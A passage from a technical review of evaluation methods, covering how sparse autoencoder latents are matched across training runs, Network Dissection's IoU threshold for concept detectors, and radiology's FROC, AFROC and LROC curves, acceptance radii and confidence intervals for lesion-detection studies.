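The two percentages can differ so much because the Hungarian algorithm pairs every latent with another, even when no good match exists. If matching by encoder and matching by decoder produce the same pair, that shows only that it was the best match available. For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.45. In the ReLU autoencoders, one low-scoring pair consisted of a latent for the word "average" and one for mathematical formatting.

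The high agreement may also come from the two autoencoders starting with the same random weights. In two of the three pairs the paper describes, the matched latents have the same index in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely otherwise, since there are at least 16,000 latents to choose from. Encoder directions often start as copies of the decoder directions, so a latent that had moved only partway from its starting point might still have the same partner in both matchings. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study, whose autoencoders for different layers all began from the same random seed.

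### Why agreement between runs is not recovery

Two training runs can agree because they have the same error. Plascencia describes a proof that, for two nested features under an idealized version of the training objective, the best solution has one direction for the parent and another for the sum of parent and child. All runs that reached this solution would agree perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the error. If the two features were at right angles and equally strong, the child would have a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest learned direction, so it would count as recovered at a threshold of 0.7 but missed at 0.9.

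Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an autoencoder trained on part of the data will eventually learn the same directions as one trained on all of it. One assumption is that all optimal solutions to the training problem contain the same directions. The theorem can hold even if those directions are not the features the language model uses.

Disagreement between two autoencoders is also hard to interpret, because a language model may represent far more features than an autoencoder has latents. Both autoencoders could then find real features but have few in common. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents unique to one run had clear descriptions, which fits this possibility, although a clear description doesn't prove that the model uses the feature.

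Results for different designs suggest that an autoencoder can be more consistent between runs without recovering known features more accurately. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK ones. Chen and colleagues found the same using best match, trying thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. But in Bal's original experiment, TopK recovered all 22 features, while an L1 autoencoder with about the same number of active latents recovered 77%. The models and data were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

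Agreement between seeds is still useful as a minimum requirement. If a latent disappears when the random seed changes, a researcher needs another reason to believe it represents something in the model. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, compares the average matched cosine between seeds with the average for two random dictionaries of the same size. It also checks whether the best-aligned latents respond in the same places, since latents with similar directions can respond differently.

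### Matching neurons to human concepts

Researchers can also match a neuron to a concept by comparing where the neuron responds with where people have labeled the concept, which involves no directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) did this for image classifiers, using Broden, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, colors and other concepts. It marked the image regions where each unit's response exceeded a threshold, then calculated the IoU between these regions and each concept's labeled regions, as with heatmaps.

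A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If the two regions are the same size, only about 8% of each has to overlap. The paper reports the number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten units for "dog" count once. This handles duplicates much as one-to-one assignment does.

According to the paper, changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors but not the qualitative results. That is a reasonable defense of using the threshold to compare networks, but not of using it to claim that a particular unit detects dogs. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. It adds that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that few units exceed the threshold even in the network with the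 most detectors. A follow-up to the original paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), singles out detectors for buses and airplanes as good because their IoU is above 0.25, more than six times the threshold.

The comparison between networks also depends on how one counts detectors. In the follow-up, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most relative to its number of units. A unit can match only labeled concepts, so a unit that responds reliably to something missing from Broden will look uninterpretable.

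*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 of these scores get worse when a correct set of concept labels loses some of its entries, and whether they get worse when it gains wrong ones. IoU passed both tests, as did the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity here compares a neuron's responses with the concept's labels across many inputs, rather than comparing two directions inside the model. Recall failed because it penalizes only one of the two kinds of error. The area under the ROC curve also failed, probably because true negatives far outnumber the errors, as they do for circuit edges.

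By this standard, IoU was a sound choice for *Network Dissection*, but the threshold of 0.04 was the weak point. The 2025 paper also tested the scores on neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's final layer, which each represent one class. Correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve were best at identifying the right concept. However, the right concept can rank first with a low score, so these results do not show how high a score must be for a neuron to count as a detector.

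## How free-response and localization ROC curves score a search

A radiologist can mark a possible tumor anywhere in an image, just as a heatmap can peak anywhere, so there is no fixed list of candidates. Radiologists have worked on this problem since the 1970s and now use three main variants of the ROC curve, called FROC, AFROC and LROC. All three credit a positive answer only if it is in the right place.

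### Right for the wrong reason

In an ordinary ROC study, a radiologist gives each image one score for how likely it is to show disease somewhere. A diseased image counts as a true positive if its score passes the threshold. This works for conditions that affect a whole organ, such as diffuse interstitial lung disease, where the location hardly matters, but it works less well for tumors. A radiologist who overlooks the tumor and mistakes a normal spot for one has made two errors, but they cancel out and the image counts as a true positive. Chakraborty (2013), in *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis*, describes this as being right for the wrong reason.

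The errors do not cancel out for the patient. *Counterpoint to Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm* points out that the cancer keeps growing while a doctor takes a biopsy from the wrong place. The article is part of a dispute over whether ordinary ROC studies are more relevant in some clinical situations. They might be if every positive image led to a complete new examination, since a wrong location would then do less harm.

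Less skilled readers get more of their true positives by accident than experts, who get most of theirs by finding the lesion. An ROC study scores both kinds the same, which also reduces its statistical power. It therefore needs more readers and images to show that one group is better, as Chakraborty explains in *The FROC paradigm and visual search*.

Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975), in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, noted that requiring the correct location can change the true-positive rate at a given false-positive rate. They described a model that predicts performance on this stricter task from the ordinary ROC curve, and their experiments confirmed it. Researchers can use such predictions instead of recording locations only if the model correctly describes how people search.

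### From audio tones to X-rays

The free-response method, which lets people respond as often as they like, came from research on hearing. In *Operating characteristics, signal detectability and the method of free response*, Egan, Greenberg and Schulman (1961) played weak tones at random moments during two minutes of noise. Listeners did not know how many tones to expect, and pressed a key each time they thought they heard one. They were asked to be more cautious in some series than in others.

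The key presses were difficult to divide into hits and false alarms because someone had to decide how soon after a tone a press must come to count as a response. This is the matching problem in time instead of space. Egan and colleagues developed a model that relates the overall rate of key presses, which they could measure directly, to the rates of hits and false alarms. In 1969, Miller introduced the FROC curve to show performance on such tasks.

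*A free-response approach to the measurement and characterization of radiographic-observer performance* (Bunch, Hamilton and colleagues, 1977) brought the method to radiography. The images contained a random number of signals, and readers had to locate each one accurately. A Poisson process described the false marks well, meaning that they occurred independently at a steady average rate.

Chakraborty and colleagues published the first clinical application in 1986, which compared a prototype digital chest imaging system with a conventional one. Readers marked suspicious spots in grease pencil on a clear sheet over the screen. The images showed an artificial chest with simulated lesions, so the researchers knew exactly where every lesion was.

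### Marks and scores

Free-response data consist of mark-score pairs. A case is one image or one patient's set of images, and it can have several marks or none. A target is a reference location, such as a lesion. The matching threshold is the acceptance radius, the farthest a mark can lie from a target and still count as locating it. A mark outside this radius for every target is a false mark.

*The FROC paradigm and visual search* gives the example of a mammogram with two lesions. The radiologist notices three suspicious spots, one of which is a lesion, and marks two of them, rating the lesion 4 and a normal spot 1. This counts as one located target, one false mark and one missed target. In an ordinary ROC study, the same radiologist might have rated the whole image 5 out of 5. The free-response scale needs only four levels because leaving a spot unmarked takes the place of the lowest rating.

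Software often marks the same spot more than once, though radiologists rarely do. Its designers usually merge overlapping marks and keep the highest score, which is a form of assignment rule.

Researchers can always tell which targets a reader didn't mark. They can't tell which normal spots the reader considered and rejected, such as the third spot in the mammogram, because the data don't record those rejections.

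### The FROC curve

The free-response ROC curve plots two quantities as the score threshold ζ changes:

LLF(ζ) = located targets with a score of at least ζ / all targets

NLF(ζ) = false marks with a score of at least ζ / all cases.

LLF stands for lesion localization fraction and goes on the vertical axis. NLF, the non-lesion localization fraction, goes on the horizontal axis.

The curve starts with a threshold above every score and is drawn as the threshold falls. Whenever the threshold passes the score of a located target, the curve moves up by one divided by the number of targets. Whenever the threshold passes the score of a false mark, the curve moves right by one divided by the number of cases. The curve ends once the threshold has passed the score of every mark.

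The vertical axis stops at 1 because a reader can't find more than all of the targets. The horizontal axis has no upper limit because a case can have any number of false marks. Despite being called a fraction, NLF is the average number of false marks per case, so a reader who makes 200 false marks on 50 images has an NLF of 4.

Turning the count of false marks into a rate would require dividing it by the number of places where a false mark could have gone, which nobody knows. Dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion gives a poor estimate of that number, because lesions vary in size and are more likely in some places than others, and radiologists do not look equally hard everywhere.

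Even so, real readers eventually stop making false marks. Chakraborty's first model of free-response data, from 1989, implied that a reader with a low enough threshold would fill the image with them. Chakraborty's later model instead assumes that each image contains a limited number of spots that a reader would ever find suspicious. That number differs between readers, so their curves end at different places along the horizontal axis.

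Many studies read the curve at one agreed rate of false marks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm*, which evaluates software that looks for liver cancer in CT scans. At one false mark for every eight patients, their program found 80.5% of the lesions on full scans taken with a contrast agent, compared with 73.6% for an earlier program.

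### Why the area under the FROC curve is misleading

Chakraborty argues in *Empirical plots from FROC data* that researchers should never use the area under the FROC curve to summarize performance, though they have often done so because the area under an ordinary ROC curve is a convenient summary. A perfect reader marks every target and nothing else, so the FROC curve runs straight up the vertical axis and the area under it is zero. A worse reader, who also makes false marks, has a curve that extends to the right and therefore has more area under it.

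Chakraborty illustrates this with data from four readers who each used five imaging methods, which makes 20 reader-method combinations. The table shows the combinations with the largest and smallest FROC areas.

| Combination | FROC area | ROC area | AFROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 4, method 2 | 0.479 | 0.821 | 0.723 |
| Reader 5, method 1 | 0.099 | 0.866 | 0.791 |

The combination with the smallest FROC area does better on both of the other measures. Across all 20 combinations, the FROC area was almost unrelated to the ROC area (R² = 0.03), and the slight trend was negative. The AFROC area agreed with the ROC area much better (R² = 0.73).

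This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the AFROC and ROC curves have the same horizontal axis and would tend to agree anyway. The ROC area is also a strange standard for judging measures designed to correct the ROC area's main defect. The case of the perfect reader is a better argument, since a measure that gives perfect performance the lowest possible score can't be a good summary.

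Researchers could measure only the area under the curve up to a fixed number of false marks per case, but that number is arbitrary, and a careful reader's curve may end before reaching it. If they stop at the end of the shortest curve, they discard much of the other readers' data. They can't extend the short curves, because they don't know how many more false marks those readers would have made with a lower threshold. Comparing the curves at a single false-mark rate has a similar limitation, because every curve must reach that rate.

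*The FROC should not be used to measure performance*, another chapter of Chakraborty's online book, adds that the FROC curve doesn't account for target-free cases that a reader correctly leaves unmarked. These cases do count toward the total number of cases, but the reader gets no further credit for them.

### The AFROC curve

Chakraborty and Winter (1990), in *Free-response methodology*, promoted an alternative, which Bunch and colleagues had anticipated. The alternative FROC curve keeps LLF on the vertical axis but has a different horizontal axis:

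FPF(ζ) = target-free cases with a false mark scoring at least ζ / all target-free cases.

The false-positive fraction (FPF) depends only on the highest-scoring false mark on each target-free case, so a case with ten false marks counts no more than a case with one. Both axes now run from 0 to 1, and researchers complete the curve with a straight line from the last observed point to the top right corner.

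The area under the AFROC curve has a simple interpretation. Pick one target and one target-free case, then compare the target's score with the highest false score on that case. The target gets 1 point if its score is higher, half a point for a tie and nothing if its score is lower. The area is the average over all such pairs:

A = (1 / KL) Σₖ Σₗ ψ(xₖ, yₗ).

Here K is the number of target-free cases, L is the number of targets, xₖ is the highest false score on case k, yₗ is the score of target l, and ψ is the number of points the target gets.

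Unmarked targets and target-free cases with no marks both have a score of minus infinity. An unmarked target therefore scores below every target-free case that has a false mark and ties with every one that has none. The area under the final straight line of the curve equals the contribution from target-free cases without marks. For a perfect reader, this is the entire area under the curve.

The area ranges from 0 to 1. A reader who marks nothing scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. Chakraborty considers this fair, because it takes skill to look at a healthy person's scan and see nothing suspicious. A reader who guesses scores close to 0, rather than the 0.5 that guessing scores on an ordinary ROC curve, because random marks rarely land on targets but soon appear on every target-free case.

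For software, this means that the AFROC area depends on the lowest score at which a method reports a mark. Suppose a program finds 40% of the targets and scores them higher than any false mark, but also puts a low-scoring false mark on every target-free case. Its AFROC area is 0.40, lower than the 0.50 it would get for making no marks. Raising the score threshold enough to remove those false marks increases the area to 0.70, even though the program finds the same targets. Comparisons between methods should therefore state the cutoff.

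### Weights and missing target-free cases

The ordinary AFROC area gives every target equal weight, so a case with many targets has more influence than a case with one. This can badly distort results in bone scans, for example, where a patient may have from a few lesions to about a hundred.

The weighted AFROC curve gives each target a weight, and the weights within a case add up to 1. Its area is

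A_w = (1 / KM) Σₖ Σₘ Σₗ Wₘₗ ψ(xₖ, yₘₗ),

where M is the number of cases with targets, and Wₘₗ and yₘₗ are the weight and score of target l in case m. Each case now has the same total influence. Researchers can also give larger weights to more dangerous lesions.

The weights can matter a great deal in a small dataset. *Empirical plots from FROC data* includes an invented example with four target-free cases and five cases containing nine lesions in total, of which the reader misses only one. The unweighted area is 0.85, and equal weights within each case would give 0.81. But the missed lesion has a weight of 0.9 in its case, which lowers the weighted area to 0.74. Equal weights are an obvious default without a good reason to rank the targets. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* used them in a study of readers interpreting chest X-rays with software.

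Both versions of the AFROC curve require target-free cases. If a dataset has few or none, researchers can use a variant called AFROC1, which takes the highest false mark on every case, including those with targets. *Extracolonic findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on low-dose CT scans, used AFROC1 for its detection results because very few of its cases were normal. Chakraborty recommends the weighted version of AFROC1 for such datasets and suggests that most machine-learning applications may involve them. One example is a program that looks for known criminals in photographs of crowds, where researchers may have few photographs without a target.

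### The LROC curve

In a localization ROC study, the reader gives each case one score and marks one location, even if nothing in the image looks suspicious. The axes are:

- **Vertical:** the share of cases with a target that score at least ζ and have the mark in the right place
- **Horizontal:** the share of target-free cases that score at least ζ

The horizontal axis is the same as for an ordinary ROC curve, but on the vertical axis a high score on a diseased image counts only if the mark is in the right place.

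An ordinary ROC curve ends in the top right corner, but an LROC curve can end lower on the right-hand edge, because lowering the threshold can't correct a misplaced mark. Its height at that end is the share of targets that the reader located correctly at any level of confidence.

This happened to some of the programs that Cheng and colleagues tested. They set out to measure how many healthy patients each program would correctly clear if it located cancer in 80% of patients who had it. Some programs could not reach 80% at any threshold, so they could not be compared this way. The researchers' own program had an LROC area of 0.89 on full scans, 0.81 on scans with two of the four usual stages of imaging, and 0.71 on scans without a contrast agent.

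LROC studies are also common in research on image quality. In *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, Lin and Gifford (2026) used one to compare four people with computer models that imitate human visual search. The people rated each image and clicked on the most likely location of a simulated lesion. In *Estimation receiver operating characteristic curve and ideal observers for combined detection/estimation tasks*, Clarkson (2007) extended the LROC curve to tasks in which the observer estimates properties of a signal other than its location.

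### Swensson's link between detection and localization

Swensson (1996), in *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*, connected the ROC and LROC curves with a model that makes three assumptions:

- The most suspicious spot in an image determines both the reader's score and the reader's first choice of location.
- The reader locates the target correctly if, and only if, the target is that spot.
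- A target does not change how suspicious the normal spots in the same image look.

Under these assumptions, we can relate the areas under the two curves by taking one image with a target and one without, and comparing three spots: the target, the most suspicious normal spot in the same image, and the most suspicious spot in the target-free image. The ROC area is the probability that the image with the target gets the higher score, which happens if either of its two spots is the most suspicious of the three. The LROC area is the probability that the target itself is the most suspicious of the three.

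If the target's suspiciousness is also independent of the normal spots around it, the two normal spots are equally likely to come out on top. When the target is not the most suspicious spot, the image that contains it therefore still gets the higher score half the time. This gives

LROC area = 2 × ROC area − 1.

A reader with an ROC area of 0.90 should therefore have an LROC area of 0.80. The difference of 0.10 is the share of comparisons in which the reader picks the correct image but marks the wrong location.

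Earlier experiments support this view of search. Swensson and Judy (1981), in *Detection of noisy visual targets*, measured how well people could detect a target when they knew where it would be. From those measurements, a similar model accurately predicted how well they would detect and locate it when there were two, four or eight possible locations. Both abilities declined as the number of locations increased. The normal anatomy in an X-ray is more complicated than those simple displays. For real images, Swensson developed a procedure that fits the ROC and LROC curves together, and demonstrated it on radiologists who searched chest films for small growths called nodules.

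Software can easily break the first assumption. If one part of a program scores the whole image and another chooses the location, the two may rely on different spots. The LROC area could then be far lower than the formula predicts, and researchers would find out only if they recorded the locations.

Swensson also extended the model to free-response studies, where it predicts the FROC and AFROC curves. The extension assumes that a reader's ability and marking threshold stay the same across images and across marks within an image. Radiologists' marks on chest films suggested that people often violate this assumption. For example, a reader who has found one nodule might search less carefully for a second. A program with fixed rules and a fixed threshold seems more likely to satisfy the assumption.

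### What each curve leaves out

Each curve reduces a set of marks to two numbers at each threshold, and so discards some of the information.

| Curve | Information it leaves out |
|---|---|
| ROC | All locations |
| FROC | How the false marks are distributed among cases |
| AFROC | False marks on cases with targets, and all but the highest-scoring one on each target-free case |
| LROC | Everything except the reader's first choice in each case |

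On an FROC curve, ten false marks on one image count the same as one false mark on each of ten images. That is reasonable if a doctor has to check every mark, since the work is similar. But if any mark leads to a recall, spreading the marks over ten healthy patients' images alarms ten people instead of one. The AFROC curve shows this difference, but not how many marks the doctor has to check.

False marks on cases with targets can also matter. In *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025) analyzed software that looks for lung lesions in CT scans. It made an average of 0.775 false marks per patient with lesions and 0.272 per patient without. The AFROC curve counts false marks only from the second group. The FROC curve averages across both groups to get about 0.45, which hides that the rate was nearly three times as high in patients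 with lesions. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend reporting more than one measure.

The LROC curve works best when each case has at most one target. If a case has several, the reader gets full credit for finding one and loses nothing for missing the others. This made little difference in the liver cancer test, because only 9 of the 164 patients with untreated cancer had more than one such lesion, but it would matter a great deal for the bone scans.

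### Why researchers resample cases

Marks on the same case are not independent. A blurred image can hide several lesions, and unusual anatomy can produce several false marks. As a result, 200 lesions in 100 patients usually provide less information than 200 lesions in 200 patients. An analysis that treats every mark as independent tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

The usual solution is to resample whole cases, keeping each case's targets and marks together. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. The researcher calculates the area for the new set, repeats the process many times, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. The jackknife is similar but leaves out one case at a time. A report on ROC analysis by the International Commission on Radiation Units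 and Measurements (ICRU, 2008) emphasizes the jackknife for studies in which several readers interpret the same cases.

When two methods run on the same images, a difficult image is likely to lower both scores, so the areas under their curves are correlated. A bootstrap should therefore draw the same cases for both methods and calculate the difference in area for each resample. Wunderlich and Noo (2012), in *A Nonparametric Procedure for Comparing the Areas Under Correlated LROC Curves*, developed a procedure that accounts for these correlations without assuming a particular shape for the curves.

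Resampling cases doesn't measure how results would differ with other readers. Studies meant to generalize to other radiologists treat the readers as a random sample too, as *Extracolonic findings* did. For methods that involve training, the closest equivalent is to train them several times. Bal's retrained autoencoders showed that this can matter a lot.

### A unified method for FROC-type curves

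Sun and colleagues proposed an alternative to the bootstrap in December 2025. They use a model of how detection software works, in which the software first picks out suspicious locations and then scores them. The model makes these assumptions:

1. The software marks each target with probability p.
2. The number of false marks on a target-free case follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ.
3. The scores of located targets follow one distribution, and the scores of false marks on target-free cases follow another, with cumulative distribution function F.
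4. All of these are independent of one another, even within a case.

The probability that a target-free case has no false mark scoring above y is then e^(−λ(1 − F(y))). From this, the researchers derive a formula for the AFROC area, which one can rearrange as

A = p · E[e^(−λ(1 − F(Y)))] + ½(1 − p)e^(−λ).

Y is the score of a located target, and E is the average over these scores. The first term covers located targets that score higher than anything on the target-free case. The second term covers ties, where the software has marked neither the target nor the target-free case.

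Sun and colleagues estimate the unknown quantities by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. They then use standard statistical theory to calculate a confidence interval for the area. The method is "unified" because the same fit produces a smooth curve and confidence intervals for several measures, including the share of targets found at a fixed false-positive fraction. They know of no earlier method that gives an interval for that share.

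They tested the method on simulated datasets with 50, 100 or 200 cases of each kind, using 10,000 datasets for each combination of settings. Their intervals for the AFROC area contained the true value about as often as bootstrap intervals did and were generally shorter. The intervals for the share of targets found converged more slowly. With 200 cases of each kind, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

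The gain was much smaller on real data. The lung study had 344 patients, 120 of whom had a total of 201 lesions. The new method estimated an AFROC area of 0.896 (95% interval 0.865 to 0.926), and the bootstrap estimated 0.900 (0.869 to 0.930). The intervals are almost equally wide, so for this dataset the new method's main advantages are the smooth curve and the additional measures.

Independence within a case is the most doubtful assumption. Sun and colleagues argue that it is more plausible for software than for people, because a program's result at one location is unlikely to affect its results at others. But false marks could still cluster if some images are more confusing than others. The method worked well in the simulations, which included some dependence between scores on the same case, but that dependence was weak, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. A bootstrap over cases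 doesn't need the assumption, so it is safer when marks cluster strongly and there are enough cases to resample.

Both kinds of interval measure only the uncertainty from a limited sample of cases, not uncertainty about the matching criterion. The same marks could therefore produce an area of 0.90 with one acceptance radius and 0.75 with another, each with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the other value.

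## What radiology learned about choosing the acceptance radius

FROC, AFROC and LROC curves show how results change with the score threshold, but someone must first decide which marks are close enough to a lesion to count as hits. Each curve therefore describes performance at a single acceptance radius.

A larger radius can turn false marks into hits. On an FROC curve, this raises the share of targets found and lowers the number of false marks per case. On AFROC and LROC curves, it changes only the vertical axis, because the horizontal axis is computed from target-free cases, where no mark can become a hit.

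### How much the criterion can change the results

Te Brake and Karssemeijer (1996), in *Detection criteria for evaluation of computer aided diagnosis systems*, tested a program for detecting star-shaped lesions in mammograms. They varied the size of the region marked as the lesion and the rule for deciding whether the program had found it, and both affected the FROC curve. They concluded that comparing programs fairly requires using the same criteria for all of them, particularly at low specificity, where programs make many false marks and more of them land near a lesion by chance.

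Three years later, published studies still gave little information about how they had counted hits, according to Kallergi, Carney and Gaviria (1999), in *Evaluating the performance of detection algorithms in digital mammography*. They compared several scoring strategies and found that the choice could make performance look better or worse than it really was. The strategy they considered most realistic had a separate rule for each kind of target:

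- **Areas:** the detected area must be at least half the size of the true area and at most four times its size.
- **Clusters of calcifications (small calcium deposits):** the program must find at least three true calcifications within 1 cm², each less than √2 cm from its nearest neighbor.

The upper limit on area prevents a program from succeeding by highlighting most of the breast.

*True Detection versus “Accidental” Marking of Cancers by CAD on Chest Radiographs* (2007) shows how large the effect can be. Li, Engelmann and colleagues ran a commercial program on 34 chest X-rays, each with a lung cancer that the original radiologist had not reported. The program drew 132 circles, each 5 cm across, while the cancers averaged about 1.5 cm. The researchers scored the same circles in three ways.

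| What counts as a hit | Cancers found | False marks per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| The circle's center is inside the cancer | 9 of 34 (26%) | 3.6 |
| The whole cancer is inside the circle | 14 of 34 (41%) | 3.4 |
| Any part of the cancer is inside the circle | 18 of 34 (53%) | 3.3 |

The loosest rule doubles the program's sensitivity. Li and colleagues regard the nine additional hits as accidental, and a geometric comparison supports them. For a round cancer of average size, the strictest rule requires the circle's center to be within 7.4 mm of the cancer's center, and the loosest allows 32.4 mm. The loosest rule therefore accepts centers from an area about 19 times as large, but it counts only twice as many cancers as found. Circle centers were much more densely packed inside the cancers than around them, as we would expect if the program really detected the first nine and most of the others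 were luck.

### Measuring how far marks fall from lesions

Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *On the choice of acceptance radius in free-response observer performance studies*, used the same kind of evidence to choose a radius for human readers. They noted that researchers had been choosing the radius subjectively, with little guidance.

Researchers took 80 chest X-rays, half of which contained nodules, and determined the center of each nodule. Twenty-one radiologists read the images. The researchers then sorted the radiologists' marks by distance from a nodule's center, in bins from under 5 pixels to 200 pixels or more, and compared marks with the nodules' borders by eye.

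At least 70% of marks fell within 10 pixels of a nodule's center for small nodules, 20 pixels for medium ones and 30 pixels for large ones. The researchers inspected 72 marks within 50 pixels of a center, and only one lay outside the nodule's border.

Haygood and colleagues concluded that the acceptance radius should suit the larger nodules, which meant 50 pixels for their data. That radius would have excluded only one or two marks that were on a nodule. A radius of 10 pixels would have suited the small nodules but rejected many correct marks on large ones.

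The shape of the distribution justifies this choice. Radiologists who have seen a nodule place their marks near its center, whereas marks on other things can fall anywhere in the image. If few marks fall at intermediate distances, any radius in that range gives almost the same score. If the number of hits kept rising steadily as the radius grew, the data would give no reason to choose 50 pixels over 40 or 80.

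The result depends on the readers, however. For a small nodule, a 50-pixel radius accepts an area 25 times as large as the 10-pixel circle that contains most of the marks. This did little harm because these radiologists rarely put a false mark near a nodule, but it could do a lot of harm with a program that scatters marks across the image. The check against borders also probably covered only a small part of the data, since 21 radiologists each read 40 images with nodules. A distance in pixels applies only to images of the same scale, so it is safer for other studies to reuse the method than the 50-pixel radius.

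Another approach is to measure the precision of the reference. *A robust convolutional neural network for lung nodule detection* (2020) took its matching threshold from a separate experiment, in which the radiologist who had outlined the nodules marked their centers. The threshold was the largest distance between a mark and the center of its outline, which was 23 pixels on images 512 pixels wide. Basing the limit on human error makes sense, but a maximum depends entirely on the worst mark, so one careless click would have made the test more lenient. All the marks also came from one person.

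### Choosing a criterion from the use of the result

In *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, Chakraborty treats closeness as a clinical decision. A mark is close enough if it is accurate enough for the patient to get the right treatment, so the radiologist who finds a tumor and the surgeon who removes it do not have to agree on its exact center.

For roughly round nodules, Chakraborty suggests a "touching-coins" rule. A mark is a hit if two coins the size of the lesion, one centered on the lesion and the other on the mark, would touch or overlap. For a 10 mm lesion, a hit can therefore be up to 10 mm from the lesion's center, which is 5 mm beyond its edge.

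*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026) is stricter, accepting only marks within the lesion's own radius, a quarter of the area that the coin rule allows. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* (2024) gives both limits, the nodule's radius and its diameter, as typical thresholds. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* (2024) describes an LROC study with simulated lesions 3 mm across, in which the researchers added 0.5 mm to the 1.5 mm radius to allow for human error.

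Even a modest margin around the target makes a random guess more likely to count as correct. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (2018) studied whether radiologists who detect a cancer also know where it is. A random guess would have been right 4.4% of the time if only the lesion counted, and 9.1% of the time if a region around it counted too.

The right kind of criterion can also depend on the intended use. *PatchCLIP enables region specific contrastive health record and image joint training* (2026) uses the distance between centers instead of overlap to test a model on chest X-rays, where abnormalities often have no clear boundary and observers disagree about their extent. With this criterion, the model gets credit for finding the general area that a doctor should examine.

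If people will act on what a program displays, the display may need to be part of the test. *Computerized lung nodule detection* (Armato, 2003) tested a program that found 71% of the nodules in 38 CT scans. Software then annotated these detections on the images, but for 8.6% of the detected nodules, the annotations "failed to encompass a portion of the actual nodule". Armato therefore distinguished the program's sensitivity from its "effective sensitivity", which takes account of what the radiologist sees. If radiologists overlooked all the badly annotated nodules, the effective sensitivity would be about 65%.

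### Estimating real sightings without a radius

In *Spatial Localization Accuracy of Radiologists in Free-Response Studies* (2007), Chakraborty and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a radius. They wanted to know how many marks were perceptual hits, meaning marks made because the reader saw the lesion. A perceptual miss is a mark made because the reader saw something else that looked like a lesion. Some perceptual misses land near a lesion by accident, so scoring with a radius can count them as hits.

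They assumed that both kinds of mark are spread around the lesion's center in a bell-shaped pattern, narrow for hits and wide for misses. The density of marks at distance r from the center is then

p(r) = α g(r; σ₁) + (1 − α) g(r; σ₂),

where g(r; σ) = e^(−r²/2σ²) / 2πσ².

Here α is the share of marks that are perceptual hits, σ₁ is the spread of the hits and σ₂ is the spread of the misses. The researchers count the marks in rings around the lesion and choose the three values that make those counts most probable. They then compare the hits and misses the model predicts in each ring to work out the most probable split of the marks observed there. Dividing the total hits by the number of lesions, and the total misses by the number of images, gives a point on a "perceptual" FROC curve that does not depend on an acceptance radius.

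The method was tested on mammograms read by three experienced mammographers and two groups of three residents. For the mammographers, with distances measured in degrees of visual angle, the fit gave α = 0.53, σ₁ = 0.14° and σ₂ = 3.2°. With these values, almost every perceptual hit should fall within 0.5° of the center, and fewer than 5% of perceptual misses should fall within 1°.

The mammographers made 113 marks. The table compares the model's estimate with the counts that different radii would give.

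| Method of counting | Hits | False marks |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of 0.25° | 50 | 63 |
| Radius of 0.5° | 60 | 53 |
| Radius of 0.75° | 67 | 46 |
| Radius of 1° | 71 | 42 |
| Perceptual estimate | 60 | 53 |

At a radius of 1°, every group had more hits than the model estimated. The more experienced residents had 52 hits, compared with an estimated 42, and the less experienced ones had 36, compared with an estimated 32. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that this radius would overestimate true performance. The perceptual results suggested that the mammographers were better than the residents and that the two groups of residents were equally good, but the researchers called these findings preliminary because the dataset was small.

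The model is least convincing at the distances where the choice of radius matters most. It predicts that the mammographers would make about two marks between 0.5° and 1°, but they made 11. The model classifies all 11 as misses because the narrow distribution is close to zero by 0.5°. But some could be imprecise marks on large lesions. The model uses one spread for lesions of every size, and Haygood and colleagues later found that marks are more spread out around larger nodules. If that also holds for these mammograms, the radius of 1° may have been closer to the truth than the estimate of 60.

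The model's overall fit to the mammographers' data was also imperfect, with a P value of 0.02. That would reject the model at the usual 5% level, but Chakraborty and colleagues called the fit good and noted that researchers often accept values as low as 0.001. The method replaces an arbitrary radius with assumptions about how marks spread, which can be checked against the data, but it can't identify which individual marks were real sightings.

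*FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks* tests the same method on marks from several detection programs. The perceptual curves mostly agreed with the ordinary ones, and the researchers attributed the small differences to marks whose classification was questionable. This suggests that an ordinary radius often works well enough, as long as few marks fall close to the limit.

### Replacing hits and misses with a utility function

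A fixed radius gives full credit to a mark just inside it and none to a mark just outside. Clarkson's estimation ROC (EROC) curve removes this sudden change by replacing the hit-or-miss rule with a utility function u(θ̂, θ), which gives the value of an estimate θ̂ when the truth is θ. For a location, this value would normally fall as the distance between θ̂ and θ grows.

The horizontal axis is the same as for an LROC curve. The vertical axis is the average utility over cases with a target, counting zero whenever the score is below the threshold ζ:

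U(ζ) = E[u(θ̂, θ) · 1(score ≥ ζ)].

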